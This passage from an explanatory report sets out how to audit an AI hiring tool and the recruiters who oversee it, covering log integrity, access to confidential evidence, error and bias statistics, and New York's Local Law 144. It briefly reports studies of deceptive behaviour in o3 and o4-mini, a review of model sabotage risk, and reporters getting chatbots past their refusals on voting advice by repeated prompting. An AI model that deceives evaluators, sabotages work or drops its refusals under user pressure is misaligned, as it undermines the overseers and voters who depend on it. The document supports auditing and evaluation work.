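A change during the year splits the records into two populations. Suppose the vendor redesigns the review screen on 1 November, after recruiters have handled 25,000 of the 30,000 reviews. A random sample of 59 from the whole year would contain only about ten reviews from the new screen, and ten clean records are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. The auditor could correctly report a miss rate below 5% for the year even if recruiters were missing one review in five by December. To reach the same confidence about the new screen, the auditor needs 59 clean records from after the change, and another 59 from before it if the conclusion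 also covers the earlier months.

When auditors can't check a selected item, the PCAOB tells them to consider why and ordinarily to count it as a failure. If the employer can't find two of the 59 files, the sample has two failures. Without this rule, the easiest way to pass would be losing the files that show failures, though the rule may seem harsh on an organisation with an honest filing problem. The same standard says the sample should ideally be drawn from the entire period, so if the employer has deleted its older logs, the conclusion can cover only the months that remain.

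### Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

All of this arithmetic depends on the log from which the auditor draws the sample. Sampling the log can't reveal entries missing from it, so the auditor has to start from a source outside the log and trace its records back to the log.

The auditor can start by comparing the invented employer's log with its mail server. Suppose the log contains 30,000 recommended rejections and 2,100 reversals by recruiters. The server should then hold 27,900 rejection emails from that stage. If it holds 28,400, the employer rejected 500 people without a matching entry in the log. Matching totals suggest that the log is complete but don't prove it, because missing entries and duplicates can cancel out, so the auditor can also trace a random sample of emails to their log entries. Gaps in the application numbers, days with no activity and a vendor's bill for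 more applications than the log contains are worth following up. The auditor can also submit a few test applications at known times and check that all of them appear in the log.

The auditor finds out who can edit or delete entries, and whether the system records those changes somewhere the same people can't access. For example, a head of recruitment who is accountable for the review rate shouldn't be able to change the recorded review times.

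The auditor can use cryptographic hashes to check whether logs have been changed. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If the employer stores a hash of each day's log with an outside party, the auditor can recompute the hashes at the end of the year and compare them. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since the employer made the hashes, but it doesn't show that what a recruiter originally entered was true. The auditor also needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it.

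Routine deletion can destroy evidence even when nobody is dishonest. Gomez and colleagues include an illustrative finding in which a company's deletion schedule purged key data before anyone had investigated an incident. They suggest keeping records of flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. A deployer can similarly make it a rule to suspend deletion whenever someone complains or a reviewer reports an error.

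Outside information that arrives through the deployer also needs checking. The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) concerns a new duty for financial auditors that applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company gives its auditors electronic information from an outside source, the auditors must understand where it came from and how the company handled it. They must also test either whether the company modified the information or the company's controls over handling it. If the invented employer forwards the vendor's error-rate report or a security certificate, the simplest equivalent for an AI auditor is to ask the vendor directly for the same file.

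### Documents written by AI or just before the audit

With AI, staff can now quickly produce a polished policy, a set of minutes or several thousand individual reasons for rejection. The length and fluency of a document are therefore poor evidence that anyone thought about its contents. An AI-drafted policy can still be clear and suitable, and the auditor can test its design in the usual way.

The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it does expect them to do further work if they have reason to doubt a document or if two sources conflict. Similarly, an auditor reviewing text that AI may have written need not prove who or what wrote it, but should check whether its details match other evidence. If a recruiter's stated reason is that an applicant lacks a driving licence, the auditor can look for the licence in the application. If the reason runs to 150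 words and the log shows that the recruiter spent nine seconds on that page, the auditor should ask how they wrote it. The auditor should also ask about identical phrases across hundreds of reasons, although these may come from an approved template.

Timing matters more for documents that appear just before an audit. Suppose the invented employer approves a new review procedure on 1 December and the audit begins on 8 December. The auditor can assess the procedure's design, but has at most one week of its use to examine. For the previous eleven months, the auditor needs the old procedure, or an admission that there wasn't one. Version histories, the email that first sent the new procedure to staff and separate interviews with recruiters help establish when people began to use it.

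Preparing for an audit often prompts people to write down what they already do, so last-minute paperwork isn't always a sign of bad faith. If they were already following the practice, older records should show it. A backdated document is far more serious because it gives the auditor reason to doubt everything else the same person supplied.

### Seeing confidential material

The strongest evidence is often the most sensitive. At a frontier developer, it may include the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. At the hypothetical employer, it includes applicants' medical details, recruiters' private notes and the vendor's trade secrets. An auditor denied all access to this material would have only policies and interviews to rely on, but giving the auditor unrestricted copies would create a new risk of leaks.

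Gomez and colleagues describe several arrangements between these extremes. With tiered access, each auditor sees only what their task requires. Generalists read policies and governance records, while a smaller technical group examines the most sensitive files. That group may work in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network connection, where nobody can copy text, attach a drive or capture the screen. Auditors may have to view the most sensitive items in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Access can also be limited by time and volume. OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, so that Apollo could study deceptive behaviour.

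Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. They propose having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share. This would be better than no access, but the summary might leave out something important. The auditor could partly check for this by running the same summariser on comparable documents that they may read in full.

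The invented employer needs only a modest version of this. One analyst could work on the employer's premises with applicants' names replaced by codes, and take away only counts and anonymised notes. The analyst must still be free to choose the records and run new searches. If the analyst could see only 59 files picked by the employer, the clean room would be secure but the evidence would again be hand-picked.

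Written answers are the least intrusive option, and they can be enough for a narrow question. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to dangerous levels of capability. METR had no direct access to the model, but it was able to make recommendations from documents about the procedure. It was examining the design of the test, and a good description can convey most of that.

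METR also reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Gomez and colleagues write that this review relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. Anthropic supplied written responses, interviews and a completed checklist, and METR rated where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. This was an honest way to handle restricted access, but an auditor in this position can't pick records at random, notice something that nobody mentioned, or compare an answer with the log. Even detailed answers are still a form of inquiry. Gomez and colleagues conclude that internal auditors who can't get the technical access they need should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

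### The RUSI taskforce's recommendations

Auditors and companies have no common standard for deciding who should see what. A taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, held three workshops on the problem between October and December 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the taskforce's results, drawing on 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covers outside evaluators of closed frontier models (those whose weights are not public) but leaves out regulators and models with narrow applications.

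The taskforce recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on terms for different levels of access, and offers an existing three-level scale as one option. At AL1, evaluators can only query the model and see its outputs. At AL2, they see some of its internal workings and more documentation, and at AL3 they have full access to both. These levels measure how much an evaluator can see, unlike Brundage and colleagues' similarly named assurance levels, which measure how much confidence an audit gives.

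It also calls for shared working practices. Evaluators should request only the access their task requires, and developers should build environments that make it difficult to extract anything more. Both sides should agree in advance how to report a security breach or a dangerous discovery. The taskforce also wants companies and evaluators to share information about security incidents and use it to revise the framework.

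Hurel and colleagues support these proposals with a table that rates the security risks of each type of access. Every type carries some risk, and permission to modify a model's internals carries the most. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long increase the risk with every type of access. The ratings are expert judgements that the researchers call indicative, so they're better for deciding where to add protection than for refusing a particular request. The framework doesn't define "sufficient access", so an auditor can use it to answer a company's security objections but not to prove that the company granted too little access.

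Much of the detailed advice would suit an ordinary deployer. The invented employer can give its auditor a read-only account that requires two-step login and expires automatically on the last day of the work. Another suggested measure, a contract term requiring evaluators to destroy the data afterwards, needs more care, because nobody can check the conclusion later if the auditor destroys everything. The auditor could instead keep the sampled record numbers, each record's result and the file hashes, while the employer agrees to preserve the applications for a fixed period, as far as data protection law allows.

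## Testing accuracy and bias in the system as deployed

A direct test is hard to fake, but an auditor can easily run it on the wrong system. To measure how often the invented employer's screening tool errs, the auditor has to test the version in use, with the employer's settings, on applications as they arrive from the people who actually apply. The vendor's demonstration copy may be one update ahead of the employer's version. A test with a lower cut-off score would pass people whom the live tool rejects. If the employer's online form truncates long work histories, testing with clean sample files won't reveal the problem. A tool that does well with recent graduates may do badly with people returning to work after ten years.

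### The chatbot voting test

The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results, which the US broadcaster NPR reported. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate for Anthropic's Claude was one in three.

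Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The company also sets default instructions for Claude on its website, and had recently changed them to improve answers to requests for voting advice. The same model can therefore give different answers in different places. In 2024, researchers who had tested five models through developer interfaces acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the web versions don't always give the same answers.

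IFPG responded that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. This was the right check, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether IFPG used the same questions at about the same time, and on whether "comparable" means the same answers or only similar error rates. Two interfaces can have similar error rates but get different questions wrong.

NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates for at least some of the voters. OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if someone reads the result as a failure rate, but the test did show that users could get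 around the refusals. At the invented employer, the auditor should likewise report the result for a CV written to trick the tool separately from the error rate on ordinary applications.

The test population matters as much as the interface. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, which studies extremism and online manipulation, examined the accuracy of chatbots' election answers and the gaps between languages. An employer whose applicants write in several languages similarly needs test results broken down by language.

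The employer's auditor can avoid most of these problems by judging recommendations that the live tool has already made. If the vendor offers only a test copy, the auditor can run past applications through it and compare the output with the recommendations in the log. As with the recruiters' reviews, finding no mismatches in 59 randomly chosen applications would support an upper limit of 5% on the mismatch rate.

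### Estimating the error rate

Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the year's 30,000 recommended rejections at random and asks experienced recruiters who had no part in the original decisions to screen them again. The recruiters see neither the tool's recommendation nor the first recruiter's decision. The auditor also mixes in applications that the tool passed, because otherwise the recruiters would know that the tool had recommended rejecting every applicant. Before the re-screening starts, the auditor defines what counts as a wrong recommendation, for example a recommendation to reject an applicant who met every written requirement for the next stage.

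The re-screeners find 20 wrong recommendations among the 400, which is 5%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so the auditor also calculates a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson method suits small percentages. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

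For 20 errors in 400, this gives an error rate of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Across 30,000 recommended rejections, the best estimate is 1,500 wrong recommendations, with a range of roughly 980 to 2,280. The result is consistent with tool A in the earlier comparison and hard to reconcile with tool B, which made twice as many errors. The result doesn't show whether the employer stays within its limit of 600 wrong rejections, because that also depends on how many of these errors the recruiters catch.

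Halving the width of the interval would take four times the work. If the auditor had checked 1,600 applications and found 80 errors, the interval would be about 4.0% to 6.2%.

The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the re-screeners. If they wrongly judged 2% of unqualified applicants to be qualified, about 8 of the 20 apparent errors would be their own, and the tool's true error rate would be nearer 3%. To reduce such mistakes, a second recruiter can judge every application independently and then discuss any disagreements with the first. This costs twice as much but probably improves the estimate more than doubling the sample would.

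The 5% is the share of recommended rejections that are wrong, but readers of the report can easily mistake it for the share of qualified applicants the tool recommends rejecting. A qualified applicant would want to know the second figure. If 12,000 of the 20,000 applicants who passed were qualified, there were 13,500 qualified applicants in all, and the tool recommended rejecting 1,500 of them, or 11%. To estimate this share, the auditor also needs the re-screeners' verdicts on the passed applications.

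### The impact ratio

An error rate for all applicants can't show whether the tool treats groups differently. A common starting point is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The invented employer's applicants fall into two groups:

| Group | Applicants | Passed by the tool | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35,000 | 15,050 | 43% |
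| B | 15,000 | 4,950 | 33% |

The ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or 0.77. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US guideline, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's tool would have reached 0.80 if it had passed 210 more people from group B, and the two rates would have been equal if it had passed 1,500 more.

With this many applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But a ratio of 0.77 doesn't prove that the tool discriminates, because the groups may have applied for different jobs. The following breakdown produces exactly the same totals:

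| Job type | Group A: applicants, passed | Group B: applicants, passed | Selection rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 14,000, of whom 3,500 passed | 11,000, of whom 2,750 passed | 25% |
| Warehouse | 21,000, of whom 11,550 passed | 4,000, of whom 2,200 passed | 55% |

Within each job type the ratio is 1.00. The overall gap exists only because most of group B applied for the graduate jobs, which are harder to get. The same effect can also produce an overall ratio of 1.00 when there is a large gap in every job type. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each type separately.

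If a gap remains, the blind re-screening can help explain it. A random 400 recommended rejections would include about 266 from group A and 134 from group B. Suppose 8 of the 20 errors were in group A and 12 in group B, so that 3% of group A's recommended rejections were wrong, compared with 9% of group B's. That would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the tool than the impact ratio alone, because the re-screeners had judged these people to be qualified. Even equal error rates wouldn't completely rule out a problem with the tool, since a written requirement might exclude more of group B without being necessary for the job.

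The four-fifths mark has never been the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, has called it a rule of thumb. Its official status is also in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on selecting employees, which contain the mark, rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

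Employers would still have reasons to calculate the ratio. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, will outlast the guidelines. Experts gave employers similar advice in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026). The mark is most useful to an auditor as a reason to investigate.

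### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City requires the impact ratio for some hiring tools. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

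The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and defines the calculations. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their group was unknown.

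The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's numbers. The exemption has a statistical basis, since one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In an example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But small groups can also suffer discrimination, and if auditors repeatedly omit their ratios, nobody examines their treatment. An auditor could instead combine several years of data if the tool hadn't changed much.

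### What the law leaves out

Most importantly, the law doesn't require auditors to test accuracy. An employer that picked applicants by lottery would probably have excellent impact ratios, at least for large groups, while regularly turning away qualified people. The law also doesn't require auditors to examine age, disability or pregnancy.

The law doesn't require employers to take any specific action after a bad result either, according to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), though other laws still prohibit discrimination. Candidates may ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

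Many tools may also fall outside the law. DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If the invented employer also hired in New York, it could argue that its recruiters' judgement carries the most weight, so the tool needs no bias audit. That argument would be weak if the recruiters nearly always followed the tool, but the employer initially decides whether the rule applies.

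For scoring tools, an impact ratio calculated at the median can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. If two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them come from one group and 50 from the other, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median for this reason and want auditors to measure gaps throughout the range of scores.

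The rules on data further weaken the audit's connection to a particular deployment. An auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it supplied its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP doesn't require the employers to have been filling similar jobs. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements.

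### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They found audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use a covered tool in New York and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs.

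In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical records and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. Some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to repeat the same underlying results, which the pooling rules may allow. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

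Missing information about applicants was a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for each group. If *x* people have no recorded group, the lowest rate assumes that all of them belonged to the group in question and the tool selected none of them. The highest assumes that it selected them all:

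selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. In DCWP's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be between 0.51 and 1.27.

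Under this extreme assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to hold, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure is probably more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do. Auditors can't use software to guess applicants' race, because DCWP prohibits inferred data in these audits.

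### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures, placed test calls to the city's 311 complaint line and re-examined DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. Timko and Schmidt describe these methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out bias audits and may gain business from stricter enforcement.

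DCWP found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some of these may have involved the same company, and nobody had yet established that any broke the law. They concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on DCWP's review. DCWP had neither used its formal enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding on possible violations.

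Three-quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also reports. Because most test calls never reached the agency, the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

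The 32 companies had all published a bias audit, so the comparison excludes employers that published none. Those employers may include the worst offenders, and an applicant who never hears about a tool is unlikely to complain about it.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them, which leaves the largest gap unaddressed.

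Enforcement may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a tougher DCWP with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The case for narrow audits

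Gerchick and colleagues conclude that these bias audits are inadequate for evaluating potential bias. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter criticized the measure from the opposite direction, objecting that an audit based only on impact ratios equates any difference between groups with bias. Both criticisms are sound if people treat the ratio as a final judgment on whether a tool is biased.

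Narrow audits still have advantages. They should be far cheaper than examining the vendor's model or re-screening hundreds of applications, because an auditor needs little more than a table of applicants' groups and outcomes. The shared formula also let the researchers combine and compare the work of 11 auditors in one dataset.

Outsiders can also check the arithmetic in published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. They also found that 54% of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rule requires. An outsider would find it much harder to detect a mistake in a broad conclusion such as "the employer manages bias adequately". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found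 no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The best remedy is probably to keep the standard calculation and require more information alongside it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a machine-readable format, and a version number for each tool. Auditors could also report results for each type of job at the employer's real cut-off, and state what share of the records came from that employer. All of this would remain easy to compare and check. For the invented employer, the auditor could calculate most of it from the same 50,000 records.

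Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to notify applicants and employees instead of commissioning bias audits. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, but without a common format, outsiders will find the results harder to compare.

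## Testing the people who use and oversee the system

The auditor's tests of the screening tool suggested that about 1,500 of its 30,000 recommended rejections a year are wrong. Recruiters decide whether those applicants are actually rejected, so the auditor has to test their review too.

### What human review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine each case, the competence and information to judge it, the authority to disagree with the tool and no reason to fear doing so. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU institutions, describes what happens when these conditions are missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged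 or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but many processed the notices without proper review because management had set volume targets.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers some of these conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Article 26(2), the legal entry in the employer's register, sets out the deployer's matching duty.

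Neither provision mentions time for review or penalties for disagreeing. An auditor could argue that the "support" required by Article 26(2) includes enough time and protection from penalties, but the employer would do better to put both in its own policy. Official standards don't yet cover this. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management. For now, auditors have to set their own pass marks for human review.

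Correct training does not guarantee meaningful review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions under UK law, even though a person made the final click. The case study is anonymous and gives no numbers, but the ICO says it frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates, who are the only candidates the recruiters in the invented example review.

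### Experiments on automation bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that favoured neither group, or favoured one moderately or completely.

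For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations had an estimated 49% chance of choosing more white candidates than candidates from the other group. The chance rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. The four candidates were about equally qualified, so participants weren't overlooking an obviously better one, and the experiment is stronger evidence that reviewers adopt a tool's bias than that they miss obvious mistakes.

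In an experiment for the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The study found that the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't remove the influence of the professionals' own biases. In interviews and workshops, the professionals often put the company's interests before fairness.

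People in experiments may defer to the AI because they have nothing at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and three other studies of such experts found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. Wilson and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate how often experienced recruiters would defer. But someone doing the thirtieth review of the day may also have little incentive to be careful. The auditor can't take a catch rate from the literature and has to measure it at the employer.

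### Records, interviews and observation

The auditor starts with the evidence that is easiest to collect. Role records show who may review rejections, whether their accounts can reverse one, and what targets they have. The auditor can also compare the dates of sign-offs with the dates each reviewer was trained. If a temporary recruiter signed off 900 rejections in May and took the training in June, the auditor can report that as a finding without any sampling.

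The content of the training matters too. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which doing so reduced automation bias. A course that only teaches reviewers how to operate the system wouldn't do this. A certificate in unconscious bias is also weak evidence. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task often used in such courses, before screening résumés. They appeared to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

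Interviews are the best way to learn whether recruiters have the authority to overrule the tool and whether they are afraid to use it. The auditor can ask each recruiter separately about the last recommendation they reversed, how they did it and how their manager reacted. The auditor can also ask what happens when an applicant they restored does badly at the job interview. If managers discuss those cases but never hear about the qualified people whom recruiters failed to restore, recruiters are safer agreeing with the tool.

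Interviews are much less useful for finding out how far recruiters depend on the tool, because recruiters may not know. When the simulated AI always favored one group and that preference ran against racial stereotypes, participants who had called its recommendations unimportant still shifted their choices by an average of 49 percentage points. Their average shift was only 4 points when the preference matched the stereotypes.

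During observation, the auditor notes what recruiters open, what they skip and how much work it takes to disagree with the system. Suppose the employer's software lets recruiters confirm a rejection with one click but requires a 100-word reason to reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The employer could ask for one short reason whether recruiters confirm or reverse a rejection.

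The EDPS also wants auditors to consider whether reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the system's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants identified something, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They seldom switched to a wrong AI answer (9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other), but because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether the order helped. Answering first would be hard to arrange at the invented employer, whose recruiters see only recommended rejections and so know the tool's recommendation before they open the file. To hide the recommendation, the employer would have to mix in applications that the tool had passed.

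### The capacity check and decision times

Before studying how recruiters spend their time, the auditor checks whether they have enough of it. The walkthrough's figure of four minutes a review assumed 2,000 reviewer hours a year. Suppose timesheets show that holidays, meetings and other work reduced this to 1,000 hours:

1,000 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 30,000 rejections = 2 minutes each

If a careful review takes ten minutes, the employer needs 5,000 hours. With 1,000 hours, its recruiters could carefully review 6,000 applications and would have no time for the other 24,000. More training wouldn't solve this. The employer could add staff or change the cut-off score so that the tool recommends fewer rejections. It could also accept that software is making some of the decisions. In the UK, the ICO expects employers either to give every candidate meaningful human involvement or to apply the legal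 safeguards for automated decisions.

The two-minute average can result from very different ways of working. Recruiters would use 1,000 hours if they spent 30 seconds on each of 24,000 applications and eight minutes on each of the other 6,000. The auditor therefore needs to know how long each review took, from opening the application to signing off. A quick review may be sensible if the applicant lacks a licence that the job legally requires. If the quickly reviewed applications are simply those with the lowest scores, the recruiters are probably doing what the ICO's hiring manager did.

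Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a four-page application in five seconds, but a long time may only mean that a recruiter left the application open during lunch. The auditor can time a few experienced recruiters on the same material to find a realistic minimum, then count the reviews that took less time. Review times that get shorter towards the end of the day or before a deadline also suggest that recruiters have too little time for their workload.

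### Override rates

The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reverse. Suppose the invented employer's recruiters restore 825 applicants in a year, for an override rate of 2.75%. It depends on three other rates:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse, and *f* is the share of correct ones that they reverse by mistake. Very different reviews can produce the same result:

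| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Of these, reversed | Correct recommendations reversed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters catch about half the errors | 1,500 | 825 | 0 | 2.75% |
| Recruiters reverse applications at random | 1,500 | 41 | 784 | 2.75% |
| The tool is better and recruiters catch every error | 825 | 825 | 0 | 2.75% |

A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything or that the tool is usually right. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but officers who examined every case carefully would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time.

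A high override rate is also inconclusive. According to an earlier EU Policy Lab account of the European experiment (2024), the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. Yet they were no more likely to resist the discriminatory version than the fair one.

The reversal rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of the tool's errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and recruiters reverse only 0.5%, they can't be catching more than one error in ten. Comparing recruiters also helps if the software assigns applications to them at random. If one reverses 6% and another 0.2% over thousands of reviews, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes, though the rates alone don't show which.

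### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test measures *c* directly. The auditor takes 40 past applications that two experienced recruiters independently judged qualified, changes the identifying details and places them in the review queue as recommended rejections. The recruiters reviewing the queue don't know which applications are planted.

The auditor also plants 40 applications that deserve rejection, to measure *f*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on designing tests of how people work with AI, argues that testers must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise a recruiter who reversed every rejection would get a perfect score. Even small values of *f* matter because correct rejections are common. Reversing 1% of them would send 285 unqualified applicants a year to the next stage.

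Suppose the recruiters catch 22 of the 40 planted errors, or 55%. The Wilson method used earlier for the tool's error rate gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 69%. We can therefore reject a claim that recruiters catch nine errors in ten, but we can't tell whether they catch more than half. Halving the interval would take about 160 planted errors. Suppose the recruiters also reverse none of the 40 correct rejections. Their true rate of wrongful reversals could still be as high as 7%.

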